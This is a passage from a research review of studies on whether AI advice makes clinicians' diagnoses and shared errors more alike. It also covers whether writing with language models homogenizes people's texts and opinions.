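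Most of the evidence comes from multi-reader crossover studies. Researchers select past cases with a reference diagnosis from a biopsy, later scans or a panel of experts. Several clinicians, known as readers, then judge every case twice, once with the AI output and once without. In the better studies, researchers randomly assign which readers start with the AI and leave some weeks between the two readings, so that readers are less likely to remember their first answers.

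Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight French pathologists classify 115 slides of throat tissue as normal, low-grade dysplasia (abnormal growth that can precede cancer), high-grade dysplasia or invasive cancer. The pathologists did this in two rounds at least two weeks apart, one with AI and one without. In the AI round, they also saw the program's classification, its confidence score and a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classification.

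This design has three features that most court studies lack. Several readers judge every case, so researchers can measure agreement directly instead of comparing averages. Each reader also judges the same case without advice, which shows what the advice changed. Finally, each case has a reference diagnosis, so researchers can check whether readers who agree are right.

The design has weaknesses too. No patient's treatment depends on the answers, and researchers often include a far higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see. Some studies give everyone the AI in the second round, so practice may explain part of any improvement.

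*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (2026), a study of breast screening in England, found that kappa depends on how common the outcome is. A kappa of 0.6 on one task therefore does not necessarily mean closer agreement than 0.5 on another. Comparing the two rounds of a crossover study largely avoids this problem, because the cases are the same.

### Agreement with a reference and agreement with each other

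Some results that look like convergence don't measure agreement among clinicians. Ahmadzade and colleagues had 14 radiologists read mammograms from 65 women with and without AI. Among general radiologists, kappa for breast density, a rating of how much dense tissue the breast contains, rose from 0.50 without AI to 0.81 with it. This kappa appears to measure each radiologist's agreement with the reference standard, not with the other radiologists.

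The more often two radiologists match the reference, the less room they have to disagree with each other. If each matches it on 75% of mammograms, they must agree with each other on at least 50%. If AI raises both to 90%, they must agree on at least 80%. A large rise in accuracy therefore makes greater agreement likely but doesn't guarantee it. Two radiologists could both improve and still agree less if they made the same mistakes before using AI and different ones afterwards.

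*Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability* (2023) compared seven experienced radiologists with one another as they rated the density of 928 pairs of images. It reports that their ratings varied less with the model's help. Real convergence on breast density is therefore plausible, and fairly harmless, because density is a matter of degree and a common standard is useful.

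### Most experiments find more agreement

Several other experiments measured agreement between readers on harder tasks. In *Enhancing Early Lung Cancer Detection on Chest Radiographs with AI-assistance* (Dissez, Tay and colleagues, 2022), 11 radiologists, trainees and radiographers looked for signs of lung cancer on 400 chest X-rays. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (2026), five clinicians looked for hip fractures in children.

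Two of the experiments used tissue samples. In *Enhancing Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnoses Through Multimodal AI Integration* (2025), four general pathologists decided whether 69 lung samples showed a disease pattern called UIP. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* (Solass, Desteffani and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists and three medical students scored proteins that guide breast cancer treatment, such as HER2. The main exception is *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026), in which six readers examined prostate scans from 100 patients.

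| Kappa between readers | Readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HER2 in breast cancer | 2 pathologists | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| HER2 in breast cancer | 3 medical students | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Disease pattern in lung tissue | 4 general pathologists | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Dysplasia and cancer in throat tissue | 8 pathologists | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Hip fractures in children | 5 clinicians | 0.49 | 0.61 |
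| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | 11 clinicians | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Prostate cancer on MRI | 6 readers | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Each of these programs gave every doctor the same output for the same image, which makes their judgments more likely to converge than if each doctor had a separate conversation with a language model.

Some of the largest increases in agreement were in measurements that people usually estimate by eye. One score in the breast cancer experiment is the percentage of tumour cells that stain for Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells. The program counts the cells and displays the percentage. With the program, the students' kappa for Ki67 rose from 0.18 to 0.92, although they had only a short introduction to pathology.

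Solass and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have anchored on the program's figures, so the near-perfect agreement may only mean that everyone copied the same number. The AI round always came second, and some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software. The chest X-ray experiment has the same two weaknesses.

### Why the prostate readers did not converge

The prostate readers rated each scan on a five-point scale of suspicion called PI-RADS. After seeing the AI output, they changed only 35 of their 600 ratings (6%), too few to make them agree much more. The two residents made 19 of the changes, the two radiologists with moderate experience made nine, and the two experts made seven.

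The task alone doesn't explain this. Ponsiglione and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Winkel and colleagues that used the same software platform, in which readers' agreement on whether a scan scored 4 or more rose from a kappa of 0.22 to 0.36. One difference is that Winkel's readers had a break between the two rounds, whereas Ponsiglione's saw the AI output immediately after rating each scan. Ponsiglione's readers had just committed to an answer and could remember their reasons for it. Yaniv would expect people in that situation to discount advice.

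Experience probably mattered as well. The prostate readers all worked at a specialist cancer centre and had each patient's blood test result for PSA, a marker of prostate cancer. The four general pathologists who read lung tissue had no expertise in the disease. Before using the AI, they were highly confident in only about 10% of cases, so they had good reason to take its advice. Afterwards, three of them were highly confident in about half of cases.

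A third influence may be the confidence that the program displays. In the throat experiment, kappa rose from 0.73 to 0.81 on slides where the program displayed high confidence, but only from 0.52 to 0.53 on the others. The AI therefore made the pathologists' readings more consistent mainly on the slides where they needed it least, since they already did better on those without help.

The prostate readers' independence had no clear benefit, and their accuracy stayed the same. They lowered a suspicious rating 15 times, and five of those patients had significant cancer. They raised a low rating eight times, and only one of those patients had it. Their changes were therefore in the right direction in 11 of 23 cases, about what chance would produce. Ponsiglione and colleagues also cite a study in which the same algorithm was more accurate by itself than radiologists (74% compared with 63%).

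### When readers agree more than they are right

The lung experiment measured how closely four pathologists agreed with one another and with a panel of 11 specialists. After they saw the AI output, kappa among the four rose from 0.27 to 0.74. Their individual agreement with the panel rose much less, from a range of 0.28–0.53 to 0.47–0.60. The pathologists then agreed with one another more closely than any of them agreed with the specialists.

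There were only two possible answers, so two pathologists who agreed with each other but not with the specialists must have made the same mistake. We can estimate how often this happened by assuming that half of the samples show the disease pattern, that each pathologist reports it in half of them, and that a typical pathologist's agreement with the specialists is at the middle of each range.

| Estimate for two typical pathologists | Before AI | After AI |
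|---|---|---|
| Each is wrong | 30% | 23% |
| Both are wrong on the same sample | 12% | 17% |
| Both would be wrong if errors were independent | 9% | 5% |
| Error correlation | 0.13 | 0.63 |

With AI advice, each pathologist made fewer mistakes, but two pathologists were more often wrong about the same sample. A different mix of samples would change the percentages, but the share of samples on which both are wrong would still rise by about two-fifths, as long as the pathologists report the pattern about as often as it occurs. They also became more confident, so each might have taken a colleague's agreement as confirmation when both were wrong.

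These estimates are rough because they come from four readers and 69 samples, and the specialists could have been wrong in some cases. But the estimates are close to those from the earlier model of a shared adviser, in which giving the advice a weight of 0.5 raises error correlation from 0.2 to 0.6.

### How many shared errors does the AI cause?

The throat experiment is more reassuring because it compares individual mistakes across the two rounds. With AI, the pathologists' agreement with one another (kappa) rose by 0.12, about twice as much as their agreement with the reference diagnosis. The eight pathologists each read slides from the same 39 cancers, giving 312 readings per round, and they missed the cancer in about 54 readings without AI and 35 with it.

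The program missed six of the 39 cancers. Pathologists using AI missed the cancer in 19 of 48 readings of those six slides (40%), compared with about 6% of readings of the other cancer slides. More than half of their misses with AI were therefore on slides where the program was also wrong.

In 14 of the 19 readings that look like automation bias, the same pathologist had also missed the cancer without AI. The other five went from right to wrong. Several of the six slides contained damaged or awkwardly cut tissue, and one showed cancer beneath a normal surface, which is unusual. People and programs both find such slides difficult, so they can make the same mistakes independently. Similarly, people in Berger and colleagues' simulation often chose the AI's wrong answer without having seen it.

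Whether the program caused the shared error or failed to prevent it makes little difference to a patient, because either way a colleague who uses the same program is less likely to catch it. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. Better training in how to use AI might have prevented the five new mistakes, while the other 14 would have required a better program, a better pathologist or another kind of test.

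The five new mistakes were avoidable in principle, because the program had given a low confidence score to all six cancers it missed. Two of the less experienced pathologists still accepted classifications that were badly wrong, such as normal tissue or low-grade dysplasia. Two throat specialists also missed cancers but chose high-grade dysplasia, a less dangerous mistake. One of them chose it over the program's lower grade.

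The pathologists also corrected all three cases of high-grade dysplasia that the program mislabelled as cancer, even though its confidence was high for two of them. Overall, they rejected its classification in 32% of readings but were right in only about 30% of those, so, like the judges who overrode a risk score, they rejected the advice too often.

### False alarms spread too

In the chest X-ray experiment, clinicians shared the program's false alarms more often than its omissions. Average sensitivity, the share of lung cancers a clinician flagged, rose from 66% to 77%. Sensitivity also varied less between clinicians, with its standard deviation falling from 10 percentage points to 4. But the share of patients without cancer whom they correctly left unflagged fell from 81% to 75%, though this could be due to chance.

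With AI, the average clinician referred 144 of the 400 patients for a CT scan, up from 117 without it. Eight of the 27 extra patients had lung cancer and 19 did not. For one patient, seven more clinicians recommended a CT scan after seeing the program's output, although the hospital later found an infection and ruled out cancer. The mistake was understandable, since the hospital's original report had also recommended a scan.

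By contrast, Dissez and colleagues judged that there were only 15 readings, out of 4,400 with AI, in which clinicians missed signs of cancer because the program had not flagged them. Clinicians may find it easier to disregard the program when it flags nothing than when it highlights an area, or they may consider a missed cancer worse than an unnecessary scan. Either way, agreement rose partly because more clinicians sent the same healthy people for further tests.

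The breast cancer experiment can't show whether the two pathologists agreed on the right answers, because its only outside comparison was each patient's original hospital report. The program's classification of Ki67 differed from that report in 11 of the 50 cases. The pathologists agreed with each other in every case when they used the program, but nobody checked whether the program or the report was right in those 11.

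### When researchers plant wrong advice

Real programs tend to be wrong on difficult cases, which makes it hard to separate the effect of bad advice from that of a difficult image. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the errors. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors choose the next step in care.

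The radiologists also saw categories that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for almost 80% of the mammograms with a correct suggestion and for fewer than 20% of those with a wrong one. Radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience chose the right category 82% of the time with a correct suggestion and 45.5% of the time with a wrong one.

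If two inexperienced radiologists are each wrong on more than 80% of these mammograms, they must both be wrong on more than 60% of them. For two experienced radiologists, the overlap is at least 9%, and would be about 30% if their errors were independent. An experienced colleague therefore still has some chance of catching the mistake, though much less than if the suggestions had been right.

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so the gap between 80% and 20% overstates the harm from wrong advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time by themselves, for example, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and the wrong ones lowered it by more than 40. The experiment may also have understated how much radiologists would trust a real system, since people who notice that almost a third of the suggestions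 are wrong may become more cautious.

A later and larger experiment suggests that the form of the advice matters. According to RSNA, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each examined eight chest X-rays with the patients' clinical histories and suggestions from a simulated AI assistant that was about as accurate as an expert. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area of the image. Such a mark directs every physician to the same spot, so it could make their mistakes more alike.

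### Losing what only the doctor knows

A radiologist can correct a program more easily with information the program lacks, such as the patient's symptoms and medical history. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) tested how radiologists combine this information with AI predictions. Each radiologist read chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image only, with the AI's predictions, with the clinical history, and with both.

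Seeing the patient's history made radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI too little weight and treating its predictions as independent of what they already knew. Underweighting the AI should keep radiologists' judgments different, while the second mistake, called correlation neglect, should make their errors more alike because they all double-count the evidence in the same X-ray.

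In the working paper *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, Freeman and Liang studied how seeing AI predictions affects radiologists' use of clinical history. They compared radiologists' assessments with a benchmark based on full information. Without AI, the history brought assessments closer to the benchmark, especially in the cases where it was most valuable. With AI, this pattern reversed, and radiologists who had both the AI predictions and the history moved further from the benchmark in those cases.

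Some reduction in the value of the history is rational, because the history has less to add if the AI extracts more information from the image. But Freeman and Liang estimate that the actual reduction was about 2.6 times as large as it would have been for an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Suppose the history originally improved a radiologist's assessments by 10 points, and good use of the AI would reduce this to 8. A reduction 2.6 times as large would leave an improvement of only 4.8.

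The radiologists stayed active but paid less attention to the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI prediction. This happened at every level of diagnostic difficulty and in every group of radiologists except the most skilled.

When radiologists all neglect the patient's history, they lose evidence that the program's mistakes could not have affected. This matters for shared errors even though every radiologist would have read the same history. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the doctor's information overlaps more with the program's because the doctor has stopped using the part the program did not have.

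The two sets of findings can both be true, although the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the AI too little weight and those in Freeman and Liang's stayed too close to it. A radiologist may trust the AI less than she should and still let it distract her from the patient's history.

### The AI helps some radiologists and harms others

An average effect can hide large differences between people. A 2024 analysis covered 140 radiologists who had read chest X-rays under the same combinations of AI predictions and clinical history. They estimated the probability of 15 findings on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

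Some of this spread was chance. After the researchers corrected for it, the half of the radiologists who gained most improved by about 0.5 points, and the other half got worse by about 0.4 points. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit.

Skill did not predict how much radiologists gained from AI either, which is surprising because many smaller experiments find that weaker readers gain most. Regression to the mean may be part of the explanation. A radiologist who happens to do badly on one set of cases will usually do better on another, with or without AI, so measuring skill and improvement on the same cases overstates how much weak readers gain. When the researchers used separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship between skill and improvement became much weaker and was no longer statistically significant.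 Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it.

Radiologists' judgments can become more alike even when AI advice benefits some more than others, so these results don't show that radiologists keep their independence. Suppose the true probability of pneumonia is 30%. One radiologist estimates 30%, another 70%, and the AI 50%. If both radiologists move halfway towards the AI's estimate, they end at 40% and 60%. The first is now 10 points less accurate and the second 10 points more accurate, but the gap between them has halved.

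The quality of the AI's prediction mattered more than anything the researchers measured about the radiologists. When the AI was within 20 points of the truth, it reduced their average error by about 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by about 17 points on average, roughly a fifth of the AI's own error. Errors that large occurred in only 371 judgments, compared with more than 176,000 in which the AI was nearly right.

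Radiologists who absorbed a fifth of a very large error were far from blindly obedient. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists did much worse, and the form of the advice may explain part of the difference. A radiologist can move a little towards a probability, but must either adopt a suggested category or choose another.

### Five years of use in hospitals

Experiments can't show whether clinicians come to rely on a program more as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows 389 radiologists in a large American health system before and after the introduction of a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The rollout began in 2019. When the program detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue, displays an orange alert and marks the suspicious area.

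The radiologists and the program reached the same conclusion on 96.7% of scans. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.82.

Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the program's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second. If they decided independently, two radiologists looking at the same positive finding would have agreed 58% of the time in the first year and 79% in the second. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 2 to 3% of the scans that the program marked as clear, and this rate hardly changed.

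Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations for the decline. Radiologists may have learned that the program was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. They may also have worried about liability if they dismissed an alert and the patient turned out to have a clot. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which makes a large harm unlikely but doesn't show which explanation is right.

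It is also unclear whether the radiologists' own diagnoses became more alike. The middle half of radiologists diagnosed clots in 0% to 12% of their scans before the program arrived, and in 7% to 13% afterwards. Larger caseloads alone could have narrowed this range, because the average radiologist read about twice as many scans per month in the later period, and rates based on fewer scans vary more by chance. For example, a radiologist with a long-run rate of 10% has a 35% chance of finding no clots in ten scans.

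The program did not make radiologists behave the same way. Five years after its introduction, some rejected about half of its positive findings and others accepted almost all of them. Chance again explains part of this variation, since a typical radiologist would see only about seven positive findings a year. But some differences were systematic. Women rejected 12% of positive findings and men rejected 18%. Experience made no clear difference.

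Pathologists using AI in their daily work also evidently did not just copy its grades. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026) found a kappa of only 0.4 to 0.5 between the program's cancer grades and the pathologists', which is about how well general pathologists agree with one another.

Disagreement with a program can have different causes. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Radiologists who did so for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of the positive findings. Those who rarely did so accepted 81%, as did those who did so for almost half of alerts. The researchers suggest that the radiologists who rarely looked were bypassing the program, while those who looked most often were checking it closely. A radiologist who examines the evidence is more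 likely to notice when the program is wrong.

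## Do people who write with a language model come to say the same things?

Texts people write with a language model resemble one another slightly more than texts people write alone. The broadest evidence comes from *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of writing, idea generation and visual art. It found a small but statistically significant effect, which publication bias did not explain. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, gives the size as d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random text written with AI will be more typical of its group than a random text written without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

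Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that people converged most when they had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and less on open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. This may be because people rely more on the model's predictable suggestions when a task demands a specific solution.

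Unlike the programs in most of the medical experiments, a language model usually gives two users different output for the same request. Writers can therefore become more alike only if they use the model's answers, and to the extent that those answers resemble one another.

### How alike are two texts?

The simplest measures count shared words. One of them, Rouge-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts and calculates what fraction of each text that series makes up. It then combines the two fractions into a score between 0 and 1. "Money buys happiness" scores 0.86 against "Money never buys happiness", which contradicts it, and 0 against "Wealth makes people content", which means nearly the same.

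Embeddings deal better with paraphrase. An embedding is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists, A and B, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

If two texts' embeddings were only (3, 4) and (4, 3), their cosine similarity would be 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. But an embedding combines subject, tone and argument, so a high score does not show which of these the texts share. Essays for and against the death penalty can score high because they share a subject.

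A third method compares the points that people make. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had a language model summarize each essay as a list of about seven key points, then grouped similar points and counted how many distinct ones remained. This method comes closest to measuring what people say, but the result depends heavily on how similar two points must be to count as the same. Among essays that people wrote alone, 98% of the points were distinct under the strictest definition of "the same" and 54% under the loosest.

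All three methods measure texts. To find out whether the writers also think alike, researchers have to ask them.

### A base model and a tuned one

Padmakumar and He ran one of the first controlled experiments on this question. They hired 38 freelance writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a related model trained further on people's feedback. With either model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations of their text, and they could reject them all.

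| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text from the model | – | 36% | 32% |
| Similarity of key points (Rouge-L) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points (middling definition) | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. Its suggestions were less varied, and writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, so the amount of help they took does not explain the difference. Like InstructGPT, today's writing assistants are trained on human feedback, so its result is the more relevant one.

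The passages writers typed themselves were as varied with InstructGPT as without it. The essays became more alike because the sentences writers took from the model were similar, and there was no sign that the writers had begun to write such sentences themselves. This partly supports the view that people keep their independence, although readers would still have found less variety in the finished essays.

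### Better stories, closer together

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers could use AI.

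Access to five ideas raised the stories' novelty ratings by 8.1% and their usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness here meant roughly a story's potential as a publishable book. The gains went mainly to people who had done poorly on a creativity test that asks for ten words as different from one another as possible. The most creative people's stories were already good and hardly improved.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers could get one idea from AI and by 0.72 when they could get up to five. Doshi and Hauser describe these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among people who wrote alone. Some later papers treat these percentages as increases in similarity itself, which exaggerates the effect. The average score without AI was about 90, so similarity rose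 by about 1%. Access to AI accounted for about 4% of the variation in the scores.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the AI but the collection becomes less varied. Forecasters who share an adviser face a similar conflict. Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors report the same pattern in other experiments, including contests to write funny captions, in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

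### Giving each writer different ideas

All the ideas in that experiment came from nearly identical prompts. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) suspected that the similar prompts had caused the convergence. They had a language model invent ten characters with different cultures, interests and ways of thinking, such as Carlos from the Caribbean, who loves comedy and technology. GPT-4o then wrote 30 story ideas in the manner of each character.

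When Wan and Kalman ran one of the original prompts 30 times, the similarity between ideas averaged 91 out of 100. It averaged 87 for ideas from the same character and 83 for ideas from different characters. Two writers given random ideas from the pool of 300 would therefore usually get quite different ones.

Wan and Kalman then repeated the story experiment and analysed 97 stories. This time, access to AI ideas did not raise similarity. It was 0.49 points lower with one idea and 0.36 points lower with up to five, but both differences could be due to chance. They acknowledge that their sample was too small for definite conclusions. Still, their figures are compatible with a rise of at most about half a point, less than Doshi and Hauser found.

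Varied advice might even make people less alike. In the model of a shared adviser, if each person instead gives a weight of 0.5 to separate advice, with errors independent of everyone else's, the correlation between people's errors falls from 0.2 to 0.1, because half of each judgment now comes from a source that nobody else has used. When everyone gives that weight to the same advice, the correlation rises to 0.6.

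The experiment had no group that received uniform ideas, so the comparison with Doshi and Hauser is between different participants at different times. It also addressed only the loss of diversity, not whether unusual characters' ideas improve stories as much as ordinary ones do. Someone also has to arrange the variety, because a writer who gets a good idea from the standard prompt has no reason to ask for a stranger one just to make people's stories more varied.

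More specific instructions may also help preserve variety. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared the structure of 6,875 essays under five conditions. AI improved the essays and made some of their features more uniform, but the essays varied more in how many perspectives they considered. With a more specific prompt, the same model increased the variation in depth of argument instead of reducing it. The study did not examine students in extended conversation with an AI, so it is better evidence of what models can do than of how students would use them.

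### When the model drafts an opinion

Political opinions are closer to judgments than stories are, because stories have no right answer and nobody needs to believe them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each. The participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participants edited it until it reflected their opinion.

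Participants changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and the changes were usually small. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. In judge–adviser experiments, people who have already committed to an answer tend to discount advice. These participants had committed to a whole paragraph and still usually preferred the AI's, but here the AI was restating a view they had already given, so they may have seen little to resist.

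About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which came from AI, and judged the writers on 29 attributes, including their opinions, emotions and education. On 22 of these, the AI-assisted writers seemed more alike. The AI had the most effect on writers whose own paragraphs were weak. Writers who had sounded unconfident gained 18 points out of 100 for confidence, while those who had already sounded confident gained fewer than three.

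AI-assisted writers also seemed more hopeful, less angry and more extreme in their opinions. If supporters and opponents of a proposal both sound more extreme, their positions seem further apart, even though their tone and style have converged.

The distortion was largest when the model was given only the writer's level of agreement, and less than half as large when it rewrote a full paragraph. A 2024 study by Chen and Chan, cited by Wan and Kalman, found a similar difference in advertising. Similarity between people's advertisements rose by 60% when AI ghostwrote them and by 32% when it only reviewed their drafts.

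Writers objected to some of these distortions in principle, especially to appearing more extreme. But in a follow-up experiment, warning them that AI tends to have this effect did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred its text. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not help either. Röttger and colleagues reduced the unwanted distortions by training separate models to select the least distorted of several drafts, but writers were less willing to accept the selected drafts.

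Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that AI could also make opinions blander. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. The 27 who relied on it heavily were 69% more likely than the control group to take a neutral position. The embeddings of their essays also clustered tightly, while essays by people with access who used the model lightly or not at all were about as varied as the control group's.

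Only access to the model was assigned at random. People chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have used it most. If that were the whole explanation, the light users should have taken sides more often than the control group, because fewer of them would have been undecided. Their essays instead resembled the control group's in content, which suggests that the model itself had some effect, though the evidence is weak because the groups were so small.

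The two experiments' results on extremity may differ because the models had different tasks. Röttger's models received a writer's position and argued for it. A participant who gives the model only an open question about money and happiness gives it no position to argue for, and it may answer with arguments on both sides.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models edit 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. The models moved the essays in a common direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, but in the corrected version the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The students never saw these edits, so the study does not show whether writers would accept them. Given how rarely Röttger's participants changed the AI's paragraphs, many writers might not have noticed the changes in meaning.

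### Do opinions change as well as words?

People may not believe everything they write, so researchers studying whether writing with AI changes opinions have given people a deliberately biased assistant and then asked for their own views. In one such experiment, mentioned earlier, the assistant favoured or opposed social media, and people's own attitudes shifted along with their texts. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that Maurice Jakesch ran the experiment with more than 1,500 people, and that those whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as those who wrote without AI.

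Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his colleagues published larger experiments in Science Advances in March 2026. More than 2,500 people, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the topics.

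Participants' attitudes shifted towards the AI's side. Scientific American reports that they tended not to notice either the bias or the change in their own views. The researchers told some people beforehand that the AI would be biased and others afterwards that it had been, but both groups' attitudes still shifted. Disclaimers also failed in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, so warnings look like a poor remedy.

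Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, adds that attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggestions, and that the suggestions had more effect than a fixed text that people read. A writing assistant can therefore influence people even when they don't use its sentences. Padmakumar and He measured only the essays, so their writers could also have changed their minds without their own sentences becoming more alike.

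But as with judges' release rates, a shift in the average opinion does not show whether people became more alike. Opinions converge only if people who disagree with the AI move further than those who already agree.

These assistants were also biased by design, and each pushed all its users towards the same side. An ordinary assistant may take its direction from the user, as Röttger's did. That may be why *Deflecting the Value Compass* did not find that users of the same company's model wrote more alike. A popular model with a consistent lean on some issue would be more like Naaman's assistant, and its users would have little reason to notice the lean.

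### After the tool is gone

If people only borrow sentences from a model, the similarity should disappear when they stop using it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested this with 61 university students in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024). Each day for a week, the students listed creative uses for an everyday object and proposed a solution to a product problem. On days 2 to 6, half of them used ChatGPT. Everyone worked without it on days 1 and 7, and again on day 30, when the only task was to list uses for a sponge.

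| Average similarity of the listed uses (0 to 1) | Never used ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The students' answers were better while they used ChatGPT, but this advantage largely disappeared once they lost access. Some of the added similarity among their answers remained. On day 30, the gap in similarity between the groups was 0.06, a little under half the gap during use, and it was statistically significant.

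Oddly, the gap was smaller on day 7, right after the students stopped using ChatGPT, than three weeks later. The object changed from day to day, and some objects produce more similar answers than others. In the group without ChatGPT, similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. The sponge may have suited the kinds of answer ChatGPT had given before. On day 7, the groups did not differ on another of the researchers' measures, how widely the answers spread on a two-dimensional map of their meanings.

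If the effect is real, it may not be specific to ChatGPT. Psychologists have long known that seeing examples can limit the ideas people have afterwards. They call this fixation, and de Rooij and Biskjaer think the effect resembles it. Liu's students might have been affected in the same way if they had all used the same book of examples for five days. ChatGPT could still matter more than a book because so many people use it at once.

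De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of lasting similarity in their meta-analysis, but they call the evidence preliminary because few studies had tested people after they stopped using AI.

Evidence from a task with right answers supports the same conclusion. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes experiments in which people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis, with recommendations from a fictitious AI that consistently made the same kind of error. People kept making that kind of error when they later worked without the AI. This is closer to a shared mistake in judgment than coming up with similar uses for a sponge is, since anyone trained by the same faulty adviser could keep repeating its errors.

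### College essays before and after ChatGPT

Experiments are short, and their participants know they are taking part in research. Applicants to American universities have much stronger reasons to stand out than those participants do. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The later essays used a wider variety of words but their ideas were more alike, so measuring only vocabulary would have suggested that applicants' essays were becoming more diverse.

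Raters nevertheless found the later essays more creative, even when they considered many essays together, because the essays used a greater variety of words. When people write alone, varied words usually accompany varied ideas, so readers can reasonably treat one as a sign of the other. In text from language models, that relationship is weaker or even reversed. An admissions officer who has learned to look for fresh language may therefore miss that the ideas are becoming more alike.

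The evidence about wording is mixed. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), a study of 81,663 applications from 2020 to 2024, found that surface features of the essays converged after 2023. The results may not conflict, because one study could count distinct words while another measures a different surface feature, such as length or readability.

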